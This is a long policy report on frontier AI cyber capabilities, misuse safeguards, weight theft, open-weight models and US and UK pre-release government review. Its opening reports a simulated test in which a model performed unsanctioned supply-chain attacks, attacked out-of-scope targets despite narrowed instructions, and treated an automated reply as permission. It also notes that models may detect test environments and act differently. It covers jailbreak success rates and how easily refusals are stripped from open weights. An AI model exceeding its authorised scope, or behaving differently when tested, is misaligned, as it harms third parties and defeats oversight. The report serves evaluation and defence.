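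Better instructions alone aren't enough. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, UK AISI tested whether the model would repeat the behaviour seen in July. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that the institute used Petri, a tool in which language models simulate the whole scenario, so that no action could reach a real system. The institute again switched off the cyber classifiers.

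In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed an unsanctioned *supply-chain attack*, in which an attacker tampers with software that others rely on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. UK AISI then specified in rewritten instructions that only the listed local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally attacked simulated targets on the internet.

Astra often asked for permission first, which neither of the older models did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Testers should therefore write any automated reply to deny permission, or pause the run until a person answers.

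OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) claims that Astra keeps to its authorised scope better than its predecessor. That may be true of ordinary work with the safeguards on, but UK AISI's result is more relevant to a developer planning a cyber test, because AISI's conditions were closer to those of such a test.

A drawback of simulation, however, is that Astra may have noticed that its surroundings were artificial and acted differently as a result. Models can learn a lot about a test environment. In an experiment that UK AISI published in April, an agent in an isolated environment identified the institute by name and inferred the identity of a human operator.

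UK AISI ran Zero Energy without internet access and monitored the models separately. The models appear to have stayed within bounds, which suggests that testers can contain strong models and still learn a lot from them. Removing internet access made the test somewhat less realistic, since a real attacker can look things up and download new tools during an attack. The setup error in the same test also shows why testers should check the configuration, since another error could let a model out of the range.

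### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Defenders can use the same skills to find and repair weaknesses. UK AISI engineers reported that when the institute used several frontier models to look for faults in its own research platform, all of them found something worth fixing. The British government is also trying out frontier models in its own cyber defence, partly because tests in artificial environments give limited information about real ones, according to DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026).

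Optimists argue that defenders have an advantage over attackers. Defenders have the source code and network plans, can test software before releasing it, and can protect every user with one patch. They can also get the strongest models first if developers restrict early access. On this view, software will eventually contain so few easy flaws that attackers gain little from a good model.

Pessimists reply that an attacker needs only one way in. Suppose a model helps a hospital's staff repair 950 of its 1,000 connected systems within a day. If the other 50 are too old to patch, an attacker with the same model can concentrate on those. A new patch can also show attackers where the flaw was, and they may exploit that flaw in organisations that are slow to install the update.

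If an attack costs about $168, as the Zero Energy runs suggest, a criminal with $100,000 could pay for nearly 600 of them. A defender could pay the same amount to run the attack against its own network first. Finding weaknesses is becoming cheap for both sides, but repairing them still takes staff, testing and sometimes new equipment. Whether attackers or defenders benefit more therefore depends heavily on how quickly organisations can make repairs, and a better model helps with only part of that work.

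If open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months, defenders have roughly that long before attackers can use a similar model without the developer's safeguards. A large software company can do a lot in that time, but a small hospital may not even have replaced its oldest machines. Over the next few years, well-run organisations will most likely become safer, while neglected ones become easier to attack.

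The published tests can't settle the dispute because none has a human team defending the network. A better experiment would test three groups of defenders on the same range: one with no AI, one with an older model and one with the same model as the attacker. UK AISI plans to add active defences to its ranges, which would be a step towards this. In the meantime, the NCSC advises organisations to fix flaws within hours rather than days, take systems they can't patch or monitor offline, and treat any analysis of their cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

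## Judging whether safeguards are enough

A model that can help with an attack may still be safe to release if its safeguards keep attackers from getting most of that help. The developer has to estimate the risk that remains with the safeguards in place and compare that risk with the level it has already said it will accept.

In the invented hospital scenario from the discussion of thresholds, an unprotected model added $1.2 billion of harm a year. If the developer accepts at most $100 million, its safeguards have to remove about 92% of the added harm. If testing suggests they remove only 80%, $240 million would remain, which is too much for the developer to release the model as planned.

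### The layers and how they combine

Developers use several safeguards because each one fails in some cases.

| Layer | Threat it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | A user who simply asks for harmful help | Persistent users can often get past it |
| Filters on prompts and answers | A user who has got past the model's refusals | They also block some legitimate work |
| Identity checks and tiered access | Anonymous attackers, and banned users who come back | Stolen accounts and dishonest staff |
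| Monitoring and account bans | Attackers who keep trying, or who spread a task over many conversations | The model may have helped before anyone notices |
| Protection of the weights | Thieves who would run the model without the other layers | Does nothing about ordinary users |

Suppose a filter blocks 99% of harmful requests. An attacker who can try 100 times still has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer, if each try is independent. If the company closes the account after the third blocked request, the chance falls to 3%. But an attacker who can open 33 accounts again has a 63% chance, so closing accounts does little unless the company also checks users' identities.

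Multiplying the failure rates of each layer of safeguards gives the overall failure rate only if the layers fail for unrelated reasons. In that case, if refusals stop 90% of attempts and filters stop 95%, 0.5% get through both. But if half the attempts that beat the refusals also beat the filters, 5% get through, ten times as many. Testers therefore have to attack the whole system as well as each part.

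### How official guidance says to test them

The most specific official guidance is *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, a 2025 paper from UK AISI's safeguards team. It sets out five principles that work as a sequence of steps. The developer first states what the safeguards must prevent and which attackers they must stop. It describes the safeguards it will use, then gathers evidence that they meet these requirements, mainly by having skilled people try to defeat them. It plans how to reassess the safeguards after release. Finally, it explains, preferably to someone outside the team that built the safeguards, why the evidence and the plan are good enough.

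The last step is the hardest, because a red team's report doesn't translate directly into a level of risk. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* gives an example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In the example, a hypothetical developer measures how much time and skill its red team needs to get past the safeguards. It then estimates how many real attackers would give up faced with that much work, and what harm the rest could do. If new evidence after release raises the estimate above the accepted level, the developer has to respond.

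This is a sensible way to connect a test with a decision, but it still relies on guessing which criminals would give up. When a paid tester stops after a week, the developer also learns little about a group that can spend a year trying.

American guidance is more cautious about what testing can establish. In NIST AI 800-1, the U.S. AI Safety Institute calls safeguards "often brittle" and warns that few techniques exist for judging whether they would work in real conditions. The guidance also includes steps for organizations other than the developer. For example, cloud companies can help protect model weights, and platforms that distribute models can set terms of service and report misuse.

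Results also depend on what testers ask for. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused most of 30 cyber requests that openly stated a malicious purpose. It never refused on ten long exploit-development tasks that stated no such purpose. If a developer reported only the first result, the report would be very misleading. A good test also includes plenty of harmless requests, because otherwise a filter that blocked everything would get a perfect score.

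### What government testers found at the companies

In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both described their work with the two government centres, CAISI and UK AISI. CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for the user. Together, the flaws could have let an attacker take over the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and OpenAI responded to some of them by making engineering changes or training its filters further.

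Government testers found several weaknesses in Anthropic's filters. One was serious enough that the company restructured the filters instead of patching that weakness.

By December 2025, UK AISI had found a widely usable way past the safeguards of every system it had tested, but doing so was getting harder. Its experts needed about ten minutes to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for another model released six months later.

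Whether seven hours is enough depends on the attacker in the threat profile, because it is a long time for a casual user but very little for an organised group. The companies also gave these testers versions of the models with some safeguards removed and information about how the filters worked. An ordinary attacker would have neither, but needs to succeed only once and can then share the method.

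The public record consists mostly of what the companies chose to describe. An official who wants to judge a particular release should ask how many findings are still open, how severe each one is, and whether anyone has retested the ones the developer says it fixed.

### Less restricted models for defenders

Filters work worst in cyber security, where a defender who wants to know whether a flaw is exploitable may type the same request as a criminal. How strict to make a filter is therefore a trade-off between hindering defenders and helping attackers. OpenAI and Anthropic deal with this by checking who is asking.

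OpenAI began its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026. Individuals can verify their identity, companies can request access for whole teams, and a smaller number of security specialists can apply for models that refuse less, such as GPT-5.5-Cyber. The public gets a version with tighter restrictions.

Anthropic went further with Claude Mythos Preview in April, withholding it from the public and offering it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, whose first partners included Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft. Participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Anthropic's post *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). This is good evidence that restricted access can be useful, though it doesn't show how many of the flaws have been fixed.

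The companies decide who qualifies for the programme, apart from any trusted partners that the government helps to choose under Order 14409. Large technology firms are easy to identify and have staff who can act on the results. A rural hospital or a volunteer who maintains widely used software may need the help more, but is harder to vet and may never hear of the programme.

If the vetting fails, an attacker gets a strong model with looser filters, and monitoring is the main safeguard left. Suppose a company approves 1,000 organisations and each gives access to 50 people. If one in 10,000 of those people is dishonest or has lost control of an account, five attackers have the less restricted model. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a few unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos Preview through one of Anthropic's contractors, and Anthropic said it was investigating. So a programme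 also has to check its partners' suppliers, limit how much each account can do, and keep records for tracing misuse.

The company can at least close an account once it discovers the problem. It can't do that with a stolen copy of the model.

### Theft of the weights

Someone who steals a model's weights can run it on private computers, remove its refusals, and avoid the developer's filters and account checks. If a developer relies on these safeguards, its case for releasing the model depends partly on protecting the weights.

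In May 2024 RAND proposed five security levels, each defined by the strongest attacker that a developer should be able to stop.

| Level | Attacker | RAND's rough guide to the attacker's resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
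| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND judged that no company could reach level 5 at the time, and that doing so would require government help. When Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025, it aimed to stop criminal groups and most insiders but not the most capable states, which puts it close to level 3.

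The right security level depends on who might misuse the model. Level 3 may be enough if the concern is criminals who attack hospitals, but it would not be enough for a model that could help a rival state's intelligence service, because that service is also the most likely to steal it.

One useful defence against theft of a model's weights is to limit outgoing traffic from the machines that hold them, because the files are so large. A model with 200 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 200 gigabytes. At 100 megabytes a second, a thief could copy it in about 33 minutes. At 10 kilobytes a second, the same theft would take about 231 days, which gives the security team a much better chance of noticing. The limit does not prevent someone from physically taking a disk that holds the weights.

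A competitor may not need to steal a model's weights, since it can distil the model by collecting its answers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in a joint report in November that much of the apparent progress of Chinese developers rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Account checks and monitoring are the safeguards that could catch this, because the extraction happens through ordinary use.

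### Open-weight models

A developer that releases a model's weights gives up most layers of safeguards, because it cannot filter or monitor use, or ban users, when people run the model themselves. Refusal training stays in the weights, but UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes it as often easy to reverse for anyone who has them. CAISI likewise treats its results for GLM-5.2's safeguards as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. A good refusal score is therefore only weak support for releasing a model's weights.

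The developer of an open-weight model has to assume that attackers will remove the safeguards, and assess how dangerous the model would be without them. OpenAI did this before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. It trained the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and cyber, and found that it still did not reach the company's High threshold. This is a much better test for open weights than counting refusals, though someone with better training data or future techniques might make the model more capable.

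Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is a more durable protection. In research published the same month, EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory, and UK AISI filtered text about biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted attempts to restore the knowledge through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens, but they could still use the information if someone supplied it in the prompt. Filtering suits cyber less well, because a model that is good at ordinary programming has already learned much of what an attacker needs.

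### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, and CAISI has published at least six evaluations of them since September 2025. The first compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek trailed in performance, cost, security and adoption. When CAISI used a common method of getting past refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

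The table below gives scores from three of these evaluations' cyber tests. CVE-Bench covers known flaws in web applications, CTF-Archive is a set of 285 difficult security puzzles, and ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in turning 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into attacks. Scores can be compared only within the same test.

| Model | CAISI published | Test | Score | Leading American result |
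|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | September 2025 | CVE-Bench | 36.7% | 66.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | CVE-Bench | 50.5% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | CTF-Archive | 32%, partly estimated | 71% |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | CTF-Archive | 39.3% | 70.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | ExploitBench | 21.4% | 57.2% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | ExploitBench | 32% | 76.2%, an average of several models |

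The American average in the last row comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Small differences between scores mean little, since GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in CAISI's own report and 24% in the joint test with UK AISI two weeks later.

In its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) also combined the results from cyber, software, science, reasoning and mathematics into one rating. It treats models like students who have sat overlapping exams, and estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together:

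chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

CAISI then rescales the ratings so that a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800. That 460-point lead multiplies the odds by 10^(460 ÷ 400), or about 14. On a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

V4 Pro performed level with American models about two months old on DeepSeek's own tests, but on CAISI's tests, some of them unpublished, it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI's figure is more reliable because CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results. The difference between the two findings is a good reason not to rely on a developer's choice of benchmarks.

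*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found a similar gap on the hardest tasks for Kimi K3, a model made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. On ExploitBench, K3 never achieved the most serious result, running code of the attacker's choice, while the strongest American models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the leading models. But it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, only three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

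CAISI's coverage has also narrowed. When CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, it found that the model's answers matched the Chinese Communist Party's talking points about 26% of the time in Chinese and 7% in English. Its report on GLM-5.2 has no such measurement. In an August letter to the Commerce Department, Representative Ro Khanna (2026) complained that CAISI no longer published these results.

### How far behind the open models are

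UK AISI's estimate that open models are four to seven months behind combines two results for GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On simulated networks, it matched only Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. UK AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has few networks to test on, and thinks its methods probably slightly understate what open models can do.

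The open models were also much cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28. An attacker who needs many attempts may therefore prefer the weaker model.

GLM-5.3 followed in August. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai tested the model with vetted security partners during the delay. Two weeks is enough to warn some software makers, but most organisations take longer to install a patch.

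In Anthropic's tests on ExploitBench, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). The difference is too small to show that either model is better. So on this test, GLM-5.3 caught up with Mythos Preview in about four months, at the early end of UK AISI's range.

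CAISI also puts GLM-5.3 about four months behind, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, puts it further back. All of these figures measure how far capabilities lag. Safeguards may never catch up, because Anthropic's simple attacks got past GLM-5.3's refusals in 64% to 100% of cases, and users can remove the refusals anyway.

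### Whether to restrict release

People who favour restrictions mainly argue that nobody can recall published weights, while the developer of a closed model can tighten its filters on the day it discovers a problem. There is also evidence of misuse. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that the security company CrowdStrike traced attacks on organisations in 14 countries to hackers who used DeepSeek's model. This shows that criminals find open models useful, but not that the attacks would have failed without one.

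OpenAI and Anthropic have both warned about open models with strong cyber skills. Both companies compete with those models, so the findings of CAISI and UK AISI deserve more weight. Those findings also indicate that the models' safeguards are weak.

Opponents of restrictions point to the benefits of open models. A hospital or a government office can run one without sending data to anyone, adapt it, and rely on it not to change. Researchers can study the weights directly, as one UK AISI team does. Small organisations that no company would invite into a restricted programme can use an open model to check their own systems.

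They also doubt that one country's rules would achieve much. If Washington stopped American companies from releasing weights, many users would download Chinese ones, and attackers would lose very little. Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy. The House Homeland Security Committee found that the United States has no competitive alternative at the price and performance customers want, and its first group of recommendations is about building one. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) argues that the American bet on frontier models may be losing ground to cheaper open ones.

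That argument is weaker than it was a year ago. In October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. The ban could also restrict "world-leading" language models. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent and Moonshot have since released models with reduced offensive abilities, and that Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship. The ban is still a draft, and nobody outside the companies seems to have checked how much ability they removed. But if both countries withhold their most dangerous weights, a restriction in either one achieves more.

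The best policy probably differs by domain. A delay of several months helps in cyber because defenders can use it to repair software. Defenders have no equivalent fix in biology, so a developer whose model gives novices substantial help in the worst-case test should keep the weights closed, unless an equally capable model can already be downloaded. The evidence for applying that rule is limited. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions far more often than American models, but it didn't check whether the answers were right, and UK AISI warns against extending its estimate of the lag beyond cyber.

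## Taking a model through government review before release

A developer that has tested its model and is satisfied with the safeguards can ask the US government to examine the model before anyone else outside the company gets it. It can go through an agreement with CAISI, which covers several kinds of danger, or the review in Section 3 of Order 14409, which covers only cyber capability and leaves the main decision to the NSA. Both are formally voluntary, but in June 2026 a Commerce Department order led one company to withdraw two models it had already released. Critics have since argued that the government is licensing models without a law that allows it.

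### Testing under a CAISI agreement

Five developers have announced agreements with CAISI. Anthropic and OpenAI signed theirs in August 2024, when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute. The agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. By then NIST had renegotiated the earlier partnerships to fit the Action Plan and the Commerce Secretary's instructions.

CAISI and evaluators from other agencies test models before or after release, in a classified setting if the subject requires one. They share their findings, and the developer decides what to change. They had completed more than 40 evaluations by May.

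NIST's announcement mentions no pass mark, no deadline for the evaluators and no power to hold up a release. A developer therefore has to agree on a timetable with CAISI, which may be hard while the office's leadership keeps changing. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). In November the head of NIST was filling in as director. The office's budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

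### The cyber review under Order 14409

The White House gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to set up the cyber review. It works in three steps:

1. A developer asks whether its model passes the threshold on the classified benchmark. The NSA's director decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and the director of CISA.
2. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, on terms that protect its trade secrets and restrict how officials use the model.
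3. The developer and the government choose trusted partners, which get the model early so that they can use it to protect critical infrastructure.

Section 3(c) rules out reading any of this as "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, as Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out, though press reports often described them as a wait before public release. The order does not define a trusted partner or specify how long partners have the model before everyone else. Officials originally planned 90 days, and shortening the period helped win over the industry.

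If a developer plans to give a covered model to its trusted partners on 1 June, the government could have access from 2 May. The order sets no date for public release, which could follow on 2 June, months later or not at all. It also sets no deadline for the NSA to decide whether a model is covered, so the developer should request a decision well before May.

### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, ten days after President Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models under export law. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required the company to get an individual licence before sharing Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 with any foreign national anywhere in the world, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. The restriction covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The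 company switched both models off for all customers, presumably because it could not quickly tell which were foreign nationals. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the restriction the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

The document was an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence without creating a general rule. Lutnick relied partly on a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also relied on section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which concerns the risk that American technology will reach certain foreign military intelligence services. The order covers every foreigner, including the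 company's own foreign engineers, which seems a very broad use of that rule.

It is also unclear whether using a model counts as an export. American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as a *deemed export*. But someone who asks Claude a question receives only an answer, while the model stays on the company's servers. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos but Major Questions Remain* notes that treating model access as a deemed export equates it with handing over controlled technical knowledge, and that lawyers still disagree about whether existing law supports this. No court appears to have ruled on this.

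The government gave two reasons for the restriction. The first was a possible way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for cyber tasks. Anthropic described the problem as narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. For the second, Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes an official who said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. A developer can repair a weak safeguard but can do little to speed up work on the government's systems. The same article reports that officials had first asked Anthropic to pause the release but failed to persuade it.

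The Commerce Department first eased the restriction by allowing named organisations and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5. On 30 June, Lutnick wrote that neither Fable 5 nor Mythos 5 needed a licence any longer, which ended the restriction after 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

### GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, while Anthropic's models were still restricted. At the government's request, it first released the model to a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" on social media. By 8 July the administration had approved a broad launch, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing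 System* (2026).

GPT-6 Astra came out in September, after officials had finished the review framework. Altman said OpenAI had submitted the model for review and called the process "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither OpenAI nor the government appears to have announced how long the review took, whether the NSA's director found that Astra was covered, or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result.

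| Model | What the government did | Force of the action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Required a licence for any foreign national's access, 12 June | Binding under export law | Lifted on 30 June, after 18 days |
| GPT-5.6 | Asked OpenAI to start with a limited release, 26 June | A request | Cleared by 8 July, after 12 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | Reviewed the model after OpenAI submitted it | Voluntary review | Released in September with no published result |

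The first two cases show what the government was willing to do before the framework existed, but they aren't evidence of how the framework works. A developer preparing a release should plan for a possible government request to release the model to a limited group first, and work out in advance which customers it could keep serving if it had to exclude foreign nationals.

### How British access compares

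UK AISI is part of a government department and has no statutory power to demand a model or delay its release. Like CAISI, it depends on developers' agreement. It differs from CAISI mainly in its larger budget and its habit of publishing results.

| | CAISI agreement | Order 14409 review | UK AISI testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Cyber, biological, chemical and other national security risks | Cyber only | Cyber, biological, chemical, loss of control and safeguards |
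| Legal footing | Voluntary agreement | Voluntary framework under an executive order | Voluntary agreement |
| Access before release | Yes, with no published timetable | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Often, by arrangement |
| Public results | Few on American models | None so far | Regular reports on named models |
| Power to stop a release | None | None | None |

For Astra, anyone can read UK AISI's account of how the model attacked simulated targets outside its instructions. No comparable American account is public.

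British access also depends on American policy. As worded, the June export restriction would have stopped UK AISI's foreign staff from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 unless the Commerce Department licensed or exempted them. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed as unresolved whether the new framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. A developer that has promised UK AISI early access should ask American officials about this before sending the model.

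### The unpublished framework

*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that officials finished the framework on time, but that the White House would not disclose what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. According to Semafor, officials later said they had discussed it with OpenAI and Anthropic and did not plan to publish the details. The same column cites a Politico report that the vetting would cover only American developers' top products and exempt cheaper AI software.

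By September, a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups had asked for the framework's release, according to Stan (2026) in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. Stan adds that the preview largely left out open-source developers. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, had also sent the White House its own request. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, according to Conner, and the White House does not appear to have released it by early December.

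A developer that was left out can't read the rules before deciding whether to take part. It has to ask the agencies named in the order, and may need employees with security clearances to hear the full answer. It can't learn much from other companies' experience either, because neither those companies nor the government has to publish a review's results or even disclose that it took place.

### What the Accord and the Force changed

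The White House Accord of 29 September did not replace either kind of government review. In this one-page document, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) promised to check themselves. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), each will have:

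- controls that monitor its models during training and use, for cyber, biological and chemical threats among others
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work and fixes problems
- an outside auditor that checks the controls independently
- an independent committee of its board that reads the audit reports and enforces repairs

The Accord covers more subjects than Order 14409 but has no formal enforcement mechanism. Its signatories also differ from the companies that work with CAISI. Microsoft has a CAISI agreement but did not sign the Accord, while Meta and Nvidia signed it but are not among the five developers with announced CAISI agreements.

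CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials met the companies on 3 December to set dates. Each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for its controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, minimum internal standards are due and the board committee should meet. An auditor hired at the end of December could therefore spend its first month with no agreed minimum to audit against.

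The Accord may still have some legal effect. Voluntary commitments can gradually shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed them, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). If someone sues a developer for negligence, its lack of an outside auditor could count against it.

The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, could change more in the longer run. It is meant to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may also let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation to write safety and security standards. American stockbrokers already have such a body,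 but a federal regulator oversees it and it can expel members. An AI version without that oversight or power would add little to the Accord.

The Force first met at the end of October. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, is a vice chair of the Force. Part of its task is to consider how existing liability law applies to AI companies. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that on 5 November the Justice Department created its own task force to work with Clayton against foreign states, criminals and fraudsters who misuse AI. None of this amends Section 3 of the order, so for now a developer seeking a cyber review still follows the order's process.

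### Whether the government is licensing models

Adam Conner, a vice president of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, makes the fullest case that the government has in effect created a licensing system. He wrote the center's article and the October list of open questions. He accepts that no single step created such a system, but thinks that the export order, the request to OpenAI and the secret framework together amount to one. In his view, OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

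Conner's main worry is favouritism. A president could give one party's national committee access to a model before an election and deny it to the other's, or hold back one company's model while clearing one from a competitor in which his family had invested. Conner offers no evidence that either of these hypothetical cases has happened, but outsiders would have little chance of finding out under a secret process.

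The government had already been in a dispute with Anthropic for months over military use of its models. Transformer observes that this makes it hard to tell whether the export order was a safety measure or a punishment. The article calls the result the worst version of a licensing regime, because the government acted after release and without a formal test or an agreed threshold. It adds that many AI safety advocates, including Anthropic, want the government to be able to block dangerous models but object to the method it used.

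The administration has a reasonable legal answer to part of this criticism. Conner calls the export order a stark contradiction of Section 3(c), but that clause limits only "this section" of the order that contains it and doesn't take away powers that Congress gave the Commerce Department in an export statute. The restrictions were also brief, and the Center for American Progress itself accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

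A compulsory version of the Order 14409 review would be much harder to defend in court. Just Security notes that the order invokes no statute, and expects courts to block a permit system that no statute authorizes.

One binding order and one request are weak evidence that this is a licensing system, and nobody has reported a similar restriction on Astra. Still, a developer would be unwise to assume that it can refuse a request without consequences, since Anthropic refused one in June and its models were unavailable within days.

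### Whether the standards should be secret

Critics of the secrecy also object to how much power one agency has. The Federation of American Scientists argues that because the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, nobody outside the process can catch an error. A faulty task in a benchmark, for example, might make a weak model look dangerous. Academic researchers often find such faults in public tests, but they can't examine the one used in this review.

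Hickok (2026) adds in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies. She contrasts this with drug approvals and vehicle safety, where agencies publish criteria and leave records that courts can review. She also doubts that foreign customers will rely on American models that the US government can withdraw overnight.

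Smaller developers may lose the most. Large companies took part in discussions of the framework and also help to choose the trusted partners. Just Security notes that the law firm A&O Shearman advised clients to approach agencies early and position themselves for selection. This advice is sensible for clients, but it suggests that good contacts may matter when there are no published criteria.

The main argument for keeping the benchmark secret is that publishing it would help attackers, which Hickok herself acknowledges. Semafor's columnist, Reed, adds that the review's real value is the head start it gives the government on new offensive and defensive capabilities, which the government would want to keep private anyway. He also suspects that the framework contains little worth hiding, because the science of testing models is so immature.

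These are good reasons to classify the tasks and the passing score, but much weaker reasons to withhold how a company applies, how long the review takes, how trusted partners qualify, or how a developer can contest a decision. A foreign intelligence service would learn very little from this information. The government could publish a procedural guide while keeping the benchmark secret, and it hasn't publicly explained why it won't.

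Hickok cites news from June that the administration had asked CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. CAISI still published evaluations of Chinese models in July, before its regular reports stopped, so the request either had no immediate effect or applied to something narrower. According to Associated Press, some people hope that the staff's informal reporting to the White House will bring the office more money and influence, while others fear that political staff will soften the findings. Publishing the results would make it easier to judge whether that fear is justified.

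### Whether voluntary review is too weak

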